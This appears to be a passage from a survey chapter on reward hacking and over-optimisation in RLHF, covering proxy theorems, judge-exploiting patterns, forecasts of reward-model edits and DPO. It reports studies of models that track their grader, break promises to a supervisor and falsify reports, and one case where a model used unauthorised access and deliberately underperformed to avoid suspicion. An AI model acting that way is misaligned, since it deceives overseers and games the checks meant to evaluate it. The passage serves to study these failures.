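Restricting the set of policies can help. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set containing at least two policies with different behaviour, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses one of its preferences. Before any preference reverses, two policies that the true reward ranks differently must tie, and the reward at that point is an unhackable proxy. The theorem applies to a developer who only has to choose among ten saved versions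 of a model, but it doesn't imply that the developer's own reward model is one of the safe proxies.

Skalse and colleagues showed that hacking is still possible when the policies are restricted to those with nearly the best possible reward, or to those that are almost deterministic. Both sets contain a small region in which the probabilities can vary freely, which is enough for the proof. The set of policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference also contains such a region, so a KL limit can't make an imperfect proxy unhackable, though it can reduce the damage.

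Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that is closer to what developers worry about. It occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, but optimising the proxy leaves true reward below the reference policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. Under it, optimising the proxy that scores the responses 1, 0.8 and 0 does not lead to reward hacking. Optimising the original toy proxy does, because its correlation with gold reward is 0.73 under the reference policy, but full optimisation lowers mean gold reward from 0.49 to −1.

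### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit something people value. In its model, the state of the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and the proxy covers only some of them.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that each of these starts at 3 and that diversity and well-being start at 6.4, which uses all the resources:

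| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first, because the starting point has too little of the two attributes the proxy covers. It then falls as the system takes resources from the other two.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. The final state may still be good if the minimum is tolerable or if people value the attributes in the proxy much more.

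Their second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm. Any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns can produce this. Suppose two attributes, x and y, have a sum that cannot exceed zero, and the proxy measures only x. If utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), it starts at −2 when both are zero, falls to about −20 when x is 3 and y is −3, and keeps falling without limit as the trade continues. If utility is x + y, it stays at zero however far the trade goes. Shared resources are therefore not enough to cause harm, because the omitted attribute must also become more valuable relative to the others as it runs out.

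The model resembles a result from Bai and colleagues, whose reward models favoured unhelpful replies when trained on harmlessness alone. But a single reply can do no worse for helpfulness than give no help, so the first theorem fits that failure better than the second. Both theorems assume that nobody changes the proxy while the system runs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that a person who keeps switching the proxy to whichever attributes currently matter most can secure steady gains, provided the system moves slowly enough for the person to react and doesn't waste resources.

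### Why low training error is not enough

A learned reward model rarely omits a quality outright and is more often wrong about something rare, even though it is accurate on the preference data. As Fluri, Lang and colleagues put it in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one. They divide it by the gap between the best and worst policies, so it runs from 0 to 1.

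In the toy case, the proxy is wrong only about C, by 4 units, and the reference policy gives C 1% of the time, so the average error is 0.04. If the reference policy gave C once in a million responses, the average error would be only 0.000004, but a policy that maximises the proxy without a penalty would still give C every time, and its regret would be 1, the highest possible value. However low a developer sets the acceptable average error, the proxy can meet it if C is rare enough.

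With a KL penalty, the rarity of a bad response matters, but only a little. With C at 1%, it overtakes A when λ falls to about 0.51. With C at one in a million, it overtakes A when λ falls to about 0.15. Making the bad response ten thousand times rarer therefore lets the developer reduce the penalty only to a little under a third of its earlier value.

This example assumes that the proxy is badly wrong about C and that training can find C. Low training error is consistent with both assumptions but implies neither. A reward model that generalises well from common responses to rare ones could have the same training error and no serious fault.

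### When competence leads to catastrophe

None of these results requires a terrible outcome, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions that would produce one. A designer has a true reward for every possible outcome but can convey only part of it, so the agent receives a proxy. The proxy is *consequentialist*, meaning that it depends on the outcome and not on the actions that led there. The designer fixes it before the agent learns how its environment works. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

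Their main theorem gives the least information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true reward for the agent to stay above a safety threshold. In the simplest case, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let s be the share of outcomes that are safe, p the chance that a given outcome is attainable, and v how often the agent must end up safe. The proxy needs at least

(1/p) · [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))] bits.

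The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. If the outcomes were sorted at random into 1/p groups and the agent could reach only one group, it would pick the outcome with the highest proxy score in that group. The designer would have to make that choice safe in nearly every group, and each group requires separate information.

If 1% of outcomes are safe and the agent must end up safe 90% of the time, the expression in brackets is 5.5 bits. If the chance of attaining any given outcome is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 5.5 billion bits. The label on a preference pair carries at most one bit, so the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released fall far short. But 5.5 billion bits is less than a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive totals by assuming that specifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes,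 and that the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes. Their conclusion depends heavily on these guesses. A reward model also starts from a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing, and any information about people's values in that writing counts towards the total.

Random behaviour is safe in this setting because causing great harm takes skill. An untrained network in control of a humanoid robot will probably just make it fall over. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world to suit it, and most arrangements of the world are bad for people. Marklund and colleagues also describe a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and earns reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a competent agent could raise its reward by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger them, which risks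 a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would struggle to get its code changes accepted.

The safety of random behaviour is an assumption about the environment, not a consequence of the proof. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), by the same researchers, acknowledges that random actions could do serious damage in some environments. It also calls a definition from an early version of the first paper problematic because it relied on what a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal would probably achieve. The new definition compares performance with the value if nobody deploys the agent and with the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a Minecraft world whose blocks are arranged at random. Performance is more catastrophic the closer it comes to the second value, which represents the loss of what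 people have built.

### Limiting optimisation by the right amount

Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits the designer can convey, some combination of proxy and optimisation level gives a better average result than the best policy chosen without any information. The only condition is that policies that look equally good at the outset sometimes differ in true value.

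The agent in this theorem maximises expected proxy reward minus a KL penalty for leaving its starting policies, much like a language model in training. The covariance formula explains why light optimisation helps. Near the start, true reward rises if it has a positive covariance with the proxy under the starting policy. A few well-chosen bits are enough to make that covariance positive. In the original toy case, the covariance is 0.21 under the reference policy and reaches zero where gold reward peaks. The second proxy in Wahi's calculation did harm from the outset, so its covariance must be negative at the start.

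"Capability" in this theorem therefore means how far optimisation can take the agent from its starting policies. A developer could apply light optimisation to a very intelligent model. The theorem proves only that a suitable proxy and level of optimisation exist, so a developer would still have to find the right level by measurement.

### Do these assumptions fit single answers?

The main theorem does not fit a chat model trained on preferences between answers very well. A labeller usually judges the text itself, which is the model's action, rather than what happens after someone acts on it. If the text is treated as the outcome, every outcome is attainable, because the model can produce any text. Then p equals 1, and the requirement in the example falls from 5.5 billion bits to 5.5 bits.

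Having many prompts brings some of the difficulty back. Suppose an outcome is a prompt together with its answer, and 100,000 prompts are equally likely. The model can't choose its prompt, so p is 1 in 100,000 and the proxy needs about 550,000 bits. But the theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing what makes a good answer to one prompt doesn't help predict what makes a good answer to another. Real reward models do generalise. In the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, all the test prompts were new, and the proxies still improved the gold reward.

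Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to allow perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. They argue that a group may be about as hard to attain as a single outcome. That may be true of detailed histories of a company's software, but it is much less plausible for answers, because a model can nearly always attain a group as broad as "correct and polite".

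The theorem applies better when a model works for hours on a task and its reward depends on the final result. The number of possible outcomes is then enormous, and the designer can't anticipate which ones the model will be able to bring about. But even in this setting, developers usually stop training early and deploy the model with its parameters fixed. Such a model isn't explicitly maximising anything, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when it would be safe.

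### Experiments on capability

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, provided early evidence that greater capability can make over-optimisation worse. They built four environments with faulty rewards and varied the agents' model size, action precision, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often achieved higher proxy reward but lower true reward. In some cases, the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour past a certain level of capability, and true reward dropped sharply.

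An abrupt drop is a problem for anyone who tests small models to predict how larger ones will behave, because the small ones may show no sign of it. But Pan and colleagues made their rewards faulty on purpose, in order to study them. Skalse and colleagues count hacking in five of the nine settings Pan and colleagues tested, and that is weak evidence of how often it occurs with rewards that developers have tried to get right.

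Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that a larger policy over-optimised no sooner than a smaller one. The tasks may explain the difference. An agent in a simulated environment may need considerable skill to reach a loophole, but even a small language model can find shortcuts such as writing an empty phrase or an apology. More capable language models might instead find shortcuts that require understanding how the grader works.

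### Models that track the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested for something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one case described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

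A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. They trained the other on documents with the preferences reversed. If the model follows the grader, each copy will write code in the style its own documents say the grader prefers. For other pairs of copies, the documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, or left the grader out.

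The researchers applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run trained for capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew from early to late checkpoints. Results changed little on conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which counts against the idea that later checkpoints had just absorbed the documents better. The rise was clear on short programming problems but weaker and mixed on two of the four main tests.

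Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and it could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest otherwise. A developer who tested it only in the first case would have concluded that training had made it more trustworthy. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports, the gap between the two cases also widened from the early checkpoint to the late one.

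These results concern behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite separate work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, which found that explicit reasoning about graders increased over the same run. In Højmark and colleagues' own tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned this way at almost the same rate, in 30% to 32% of transcripts. A monitor that only counted such remarks could therefore miss a large change in how much the grader influences the model.

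The later checkpoints were more capable, but they had also spent longer earning reward from graders, and the study can't separate these two explanations for the rise. Training a model specifically to cheat had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model that had learned to cheat less thoroughly, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

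The evidence also concerns graders in general, and the documents described automatic code graders, not reward models trained on human preferences. The same tendency would still matter for a learned preference objective, because a policy that works out what each judge rewards can look for another empty phrase once the judge rejects the first. A policy that has learned only the first phrase loses its advantage at that point.

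Some models have also considered whether someone might check their work. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is an adversarial Goodhart effect, which Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to produce.

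## Can one predict which shortcut a model will find?

A judge model with one weakness usually has several, and its error rates don't predict which one a policy will exploit. In the training run that collapsed into empty openers, the policy settled almost entirely on "Thought Process:". But when Zhao and colleagues tested the same judge on questions from many subjects, it accepted "Solution" (69%) slightly more often than "Thought process:" (67%).

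Two studies from November 2026 try to forecast such outcomes before training starts. One predicts which meaningless response a policy will exploit first, and the other predicts how a policy's style will change when developers edit its reward model.

### Why a judge's accuracy is a poor guide

A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. Programs that compare answers by fixed rules rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because they were in an unexpected format, so the researchers had a small judge model recheck every rejected answer.

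One experiment compared a general-purpose judge with 1.5 billion parameters to a version of it trained further for grading. The further-trained judge did better on a fixed set of answers, but the policy trained with it learned to exploit it. That policy peaked at an average of 55.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the policy trained with the original judge. The original judge also accepted many meaningless responses in tests, but the policy trained with it did not exploit this weakness.

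### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the fact that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They define a pattern's *exposure* as

exposure = N · p · FPR,

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. Exposure is the number of undeserved rewards per step that the pattern would earn if the policy stayed as it was.

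Suppose a policy generates 256 responses per step. In 2% of them, it claims that its "advanced algorithms" have shown the answer to be correct, and the judge accepts 61% of these responses. In another 1%, it claims that unnamed theorems prove the answer, and the judge accepts 90% of these.

- Boast: 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 rewarded responses per step
- Appeal to theorems: 256 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 2.3 rewarded responses per step

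The boast has the highest exposure, because the policy tries it twice as often as the appeal to theorems. Someone who tested only the judge would worry most about the appeal to theorems.

Lyu and colleagues ran this case twice. They trained a policy on examples containing the two patterns in these shares, but it learned the appeal to theorems less well than the boast. In the first run, it produced the appeal in 0.6% of its responses and the boast in 2.1%, which gave exposures of 1.35 and 3.33. The policy exploited the boast first in both runs, at step 60 in the first and step 50 in the second.

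### Planting patterns at different doses

Ordinary policies almost never produce such responses. The policy in these experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced them in 19 of 174,760 answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted 14 patterns in it. Thirteen came from Huang and colleagues and included a lone "{", random characters, the word "True" and a fake system notice. The fourteenth was the reasoning opener "Thought process:".

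The researchers planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three versions of the policy and rotated these doses so that every pattern appeared once at each dose, which made a pattern's dose unrelated to how easily it fooled a judge.

To measure both factors, they then tested each pattern on 471 problems with seven judges of 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, and sampled thousands of answers from each version of the policy to see how often it produced each pattern. After recording the exposures, they trained each policy for 300 steps with the judge's verdict as its only reward and no KL penalty.

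The 36 main runs consisted of:

- 24 runs that combined four judges, three versions of the policy, and either easy or hard problems
- 9 runs with the three other judges, on hard problems only
- 3 control runs on hard problems, with no planted patterns

Every ten steps, the researchers tested the policy on 100 problems, twice each. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two tests in a row.

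### How well exposure predicted the first exploit

Policies exploited a pattern in 12 of the main runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of the judge's false-positive rate and the policy's own tendency to produce the pattern. Ranking patterns by the false-positive rate alone identified the first exploit in six runs, and ranking them by the policy's tendency alone identified it in two. In five runs, the first exploit ranked highest on neither factor.

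The researchers also ran two smaller tests. In one, they planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total, and chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with one of the two factors. In the other, they repeated four main runs with a rule that blocked one pattern, as if a developer had patched it.

| Method of prediction | Main runs (12 with an exploit) | Two planted patterns (6 runs) | One pattern blocked (4 runs) |
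|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| How often the policy produces the pattern | 2 | 4 | 2 |

This is strong evidence that both factors matter, though the 12 main runs are not fully independent because they started from only three versions of the policy. The tests with two patterns also favoured clear-cut cases. The researchers required the highest exposure to be at least 1.3 times the next, and dropped one pair whose prediction was unstable. Exposure may predict less accurately when it is nearly equal for both patterns.

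Blocking a single pattern did little to stop the policy from exploiting the judge. When the researchers blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited in the original run, the policy exploited another one only 10 or 20 steps later. It exploited the original pattern again when they instead blocked the one that the judge accepted most often. A developer who fixes a judge's worst weakness may therefore be fixing one that the policy wasn't going to use.

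Exposure also explains why training exploited Huang and colleagues' further-trained judge more often than the original, even though the further-trained judge was more accurate. With the same three starting policies and hard problems, training exploited the further-trained judge in all three runs and the original in one. The further-trained judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%.

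The timing of the first exploit was also roughly predictable. In the main runs, the number of steps before it appeared was about 280 divided by the exposure, as if a policy needed a roughly fixed number of undeserved rewards. By this rule, the boast should have appeared at steps 82 and 81 in its two runs. It appeared at steps 60 and 50, within the predicted ranges, but these were wide (44 to 153 for the first run). All six runs with two planted patterns reached their first exploit earlier than the central prediction.

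### Why the policies exploited only hard problems

On easy problems, no policy exploited any judge, even when a pattern's exposure was as high as 9.4. The reason is the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy answers each problem several times, here eight. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training reinforces that response.

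If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses, each accepted response has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

An accepted response gets an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, but only 0.35 if the judge accepts seven. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. An accepted response therefore had an advantage of about 1.8 on a hard problem and 0.7 on an easy one, so an exploit counted for about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem.

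Most of this difference comes from subtracting the average, which alone would give a ratio of about 2.2. The rest comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that this division gives extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts, where nearly all responses receive the same reward.

Training also makes a pattern less likely each time the judge rejects it, so on average it reinforces the pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other responses. The judge accepted the boast 61% of the time, far above the 21% typical of hard problems but slightly below the 64% typical of easy ones. On easy problems, the policy would do at least as well by trying to solve them.

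Lyu and colleagues built this into a refined score,

p(FPR − q)/√(q(1 − q)),

where q is now the share of all the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. It ranked the first exploit highest in all 12 main runs, as exposure did, and was better at separating the patterns that policies exploited from those they did not. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.993 and exposure 0.974. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole effect.

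### Takeovers and unplanted patterns

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it can't predict what happens after the first exploit. In one of the two runs with the boast, the policy also began to exploit the appeal to theorems 20 steps later, and by step 300 the appeal had replaced the boast. Once most responses in each group contained the boast, the average acceptance rate approached 61%, and boasting no longer brought any advantage. The appeal to theorems still brought one, because the judge accepted it 90% of the time. In the other run, the policy had stopped producing the appeal by then, so the boast remained.

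Six runs had a later exploit of this kind, and in each one the judge accepted the later exploit more often than the pattern before it. The judge's false-positive rate on a pattern is therefore more useful for predicting which exploit a policy may eventually adopt than which it adopts first, provided the policy still produces that pattern occasionally.

The greatest limitation is the planting. None of the three control runs led to an exploit. At the policy's natural rates, exposure would be below 0.03 even if the judge accepted every meaningless response. At that exposure, the timing rule would put the first exploit at around step 11,000, but this extrapolates far beyond the data.

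Other policies, including Zhao and colleagues', have found such patterns without anyone planting them. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) reports runaway false positives against a 30-billion-parameter judge in 5 of 10 runs on one set of mathematics problems and 3 of 10 on another. A 7-billion-parameter policy exploited the same judge less than the paper's usual 0.5-billion-parameter policy did. Either the policies that found these patterns had higher natural rates of producing them at the start, or they reached them by a route that exposure at the start does not capture.

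Experiments with programming tasks also suggest that a low starting rate is only partly reassuring. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen3-8B's cheating rate on a separate set of programming problems rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that a policy that cheated more at the start could take longer to begin cheating in half of its responses. The order of the training problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem all changed the timing.

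### Forecasting the effect of a new reward model

Many policies gradually add length, headers and lists without ever collapsing into a meaningless phrase. Developers respond by editing the reward model, for example by adding a penalty or retraining it on more data, but they usually have to train a policy to find out whether the edit worked. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, predict an edit's effect from responses the current policy has already written, scored by both the old and the new reward model.

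Their rule follows from a small training step. Suppose that the step multiplies each response's probability by e^(ηr), where r is its reward and η is a small number, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Let f be some feature of a response, such as its number of headers. The average of f after the step is

E[f · e^(ηr)] / E[e^(ηr)] ≈ (E[f] + η E[f · r]) / (1 + η E[r]) ≈ E[f] + η(E[f · r] − E[f] · E[r]).

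The final bracket is the covariance of f and r. One step therefore changes the feature's average by about η · Cov(f, r). If developers replace r_old with r_new, the change differs by η · Cov(f, Δr), where Δr = r_new − r_old. Training compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt, so the covariance must be computed within each prompt and then averaged over prompts.

Over many steps, the forecast becomes

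change in feature ≈ κ · Cov(f, Δr).

Early in training, κ is about η times the number of steps. At the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, it would be 1/λ to first order. In the main experiment λ was 0.005, so 1/λ was 200, but the fitted values of κ after 200 steps were only 41 to 49. The policies had moved between a fifth and a quarter as far as the optimum would imply.

### Feature prices

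A more obvious way to make the forecast is to use each feature's *price*, which Wang and colleagues define as the average fall in the reward model's score when the feature is deleted from a response and everything else stays the same. The price forecast multiplies the change in each price by the covariance between features, so it accounts for features that tend to appear together, such as headers and lists.

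The two forecasts agree if the reward model adds up a fixed value for each feature, but real reward models don't work that way. In one test, deleting headers and bold text lowered a response's score by 0.17 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting all three lowered it by 0.49.

An invented example shows what prices can miss. A policy gives four responses to one prompt, and a new reward model changes their scores as follows:

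| Headers | Words | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.3 |

Deleting four headers now lowers the score by 0.1 more than before in the short response and by 0.3 more in the long one. The reduction has grown by 0.2 on average, or 0.05 per header. The variance of the number of headers is 4, so the forecast based on deletions is proportional to 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. The covariance of the number of headers with the change in score is also 0.2, so both forecasts are for more headers.

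The two forecasts differ on length. Headers are equally common in short and long responses here, so the price forecast predicts no change in length. But the covariance of word count with the change in score is 5, because the largest gain went to a long response, so the covariance forecast predicts longer responses.

### Testing the forecast in 54 training runs

Wang and colleagues used six policies of 1.7 billion parameters, each already trained for more than 600 steps against a learned reward model. They retrained that reward model on pairs of a response and the same response with one feature removed, shifting the labels to raise or lower the value it gave the feature.

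The researchers used this method to vary the reward for four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. This produced eight edited reward models. They also trained a control model on the same pairs with unshifted labels. Each of the six policies then trained for another 200 steps against each of the nine reward models, for a total of 54 runs. The researchers fixed every forecast before the runs began.

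With two of the edited models, responses grew so long that 48% and 30% of them reached the length limit. The researchers excluded both models from the main analysis under a rule set in advance. The remaining six edits, with four features each, gave 24 directions to forecast. Twenty of the forecasts had the same sign for all six policies, and all 20 were correct.

This is less impressive because the price forecast also got all 20 right. The two forecasts differed in how well they predicted the size of the changes. For headers, list markers and length, the covariance forecast explained 82% of the squared change, measured in standard deviations, and the price forecast explained 50%. Nearly all of the difference came from length, where the figures were 84% and 7%. Leaving out the two runaway edits did not help the covariance forecast, which explained 83% with all eight edits included, compared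 with 15% for the price forecast.

These percentages rely on a value of κ fitted for each feature after the runs. A stricter test kept the κ values from the earlier runs and applied them to real upgrades, in which three policies switched to one of three reward models trained on far more data than the original. The covariance forecast got the direction right in all seven cases where its sign was the same for every policy, and it explained 66% of the change. Because κ was not refitted, this result does test whether the method can predict the size of a change, though only for small policies from the same set-up.

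### Forecasting the proxy–gold gap

More headers are harmless if the answers are still good. The same formula can also forecast the gap between proxy and gold reward if f is a response's proxy reward minus its gold reward. Wang and colleagues used the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold reward. They measured the gap with the original reward model as the proxy, even when they had trained the policy against an edited one.

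Between steps 20 and 30, the forecast ranked the six designed edits almost perfectly by their effect on the gap, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. The edit with the best forecast, which lowered the weight on headers and raised the weight on list markers, narrowed the gap by 0.03 standard deviations early on. By the end it had widened the gap by 0.23, more than any other edit. Almost all of the late change was in gold reward. A short trial run would also have misled developers, because the early results put the edits in the wrong order.

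The real upgrades did not reverse. Each narrowed the gap, as forecast, and their order was the same at step 200 as at the start. With only three upgrades, the order would be right by chance one time in six, but the researchers later repeated the runs with three more policies, and the predicted sign was right in all 18 cases.

It is unclear why only the designed edits reversed. The policies that moved furthest from their starting point tended to end with the widest gaps, and they moved furthest after a reduction in the penalty for headers, which none of the upgrades included. In a follow-up experiment with equal increases and reductions in the penalty, the policies again moved further after a reduction, but gold reward did not consistently fall as the distance grew.

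The size of the forecasts may also matter. The covariance with the gap was between −0.009 and 0.009 for the designed edits, but −0.065 for the best upgrade and −0.033 for the worst. The designed edits changed style and had almost no first-order effect on the gap, so later changes could easily outweigh that effect. The upgrades improved the reward model, and that advantage may have lasted.

### One rule for sudden and gradual changes

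The two methods look unrelated, but they rest on the same mathematics. Let f be 1 if a response shows a certain pattern and 0 otherwise, and let the reward be 1 if the judge accepts the response and 0 otherwise. Their covariance is

E[f · r] − E[f] · E[r] = p · FPR − p · q = p(FPR − q).

This is the refined score of Lyu and colleagues before they divide it by the standard deviation. Exposure is the same quantity without q, multiplied by the number of responses per step.

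The difference is in how the covariance changes during training. Suppose that a judge accepts the boast 61% of the time and everything else 21% of the time. When 2% of responses are boasts, the covariance is 0.008. When 40% are, it is 0.096, or 12 times as large. The growth of a rare pattern therefore accelerates as the pattern becomes more common, and a policy that looked normal for 50 steps can collapse within the next few dozen. Headers were already common in Wang and colleagues' policies, with more than a dozen header or bold elements in a typical response, so the style drifted gradually instead of accelerating in this way.

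Gradual drift can still lead a policy to abandon its task. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained policies against two reward models that could not check facts. Policies trained against the Qwen-based model invented details in response to 97% to 100% of questions about things that do not exist. Those trained against the Llama-based model left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the policy, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

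The inventions were partly predictable from the reward scores. On answers from the untrained policies, the Qwen-based reward model already scored invented details above admissions of ignorance. The evasions were harder to predict, because the Llama-based reward model scored evasion neither higher nor lower on answers from the untrained Qwen policy. It scored evasion clearly higher only on answers written after training.

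A forecast made only at the start can therefore miss a shortcut that becomes attractive later. The takeovers in Lyu and colleagues' runs happen for the same reason, since the first exploit raises q and changes which patterns earn reward. Wang and colleagues recommend recomputing the covariance at checkpoints. When they did so after a price cut, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled in one setting and changed sign in another.

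### What a large model would require

A developer would need a better list of patterns before using exposure on a large model. The 14 in the study came mostly from failures of small judges, and newer judges accept few of them. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "{" on 85% of problems but no other pattern on more than about 3%. Qwen3.8-27B, which the researchers tested but did not train against, accepted none on more than 1.5%. Probably nobody has listed the shortcuts that matter against such judges. A developer could look for them by sampling responses from the starting policy, having people or a stronger checker regrade those that the judge accepts, and grouping the judge's mistakes.

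Detecting rare mistakes takes many samples. If a pattern doesn't appear in 4,000 responses, a developer can be 95% confident only that the policy produces it less than 0.075% of the time. It is uncertain how much such a rare pattern would matter in a larger run, because Lyu and colleagues never varied the number of responses per step. Doubling that number would double how often the pattern appears in each step, but GRPO averages over the batch, so each undeserved reward may count for half as much.

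Small runs could help answer such questions. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on programming problems, then used it to predict when a 4-billion-parameter model would start to cheat in most of its responses. The typical error was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five runs of the larger model. The rewards came from tests rather than a judge, and both models had the same loopholes available, so it is still unknown whether the method works for a model hundreds of times larger that can find loopholes the small one can't.

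The covariance forecast is easier to apply because it needs only a few thousand responses scored by two reward models. Predicting the size of a change also requires estimating κ from a past edit in the same training set-up. Predicting the gap requires a gold reward that is more reliable than the new reward model, and such a gold reward may not exist for the strongest models.

Neither method can detect a shortcut that is absent from the sampled responses, because its exposure and covariance are then both zero. This limitation matters more for models that can reason about how they are graded. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained a model on tasks with a flawed check and regularly asked it about its own work. The model could identify what the check rewarded by about step 47 and reason about how to exploit it by about step 103, but sustained cheating began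 only around step 164. Direct questions may therefore give a warning before the shortcut appears in such a model's ordinary responses.

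## Does the problem go away without a separate reward model?

Over-optimisation still happens in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without first fitting a reward model whose score the policy could exploit. The policy itself acts as the reward model, and the training loss can keep falling while the policy moves towards responses that nobody compared.

### How a policy becomes its own reward model

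DPO starts from the formula for the KL-regularised optimum, rearranged to give the reward:

r(y) = λ log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z.

If we know the optimal policy, we therefore know the reward up to a constant. That constant includes Z, which nobody can compute for real text, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the steps and arrive at the DPO loss for a pair with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l:

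loss = −log σ(λ log[π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)] − λ log[π(y_l)/π₀(y_l)]).

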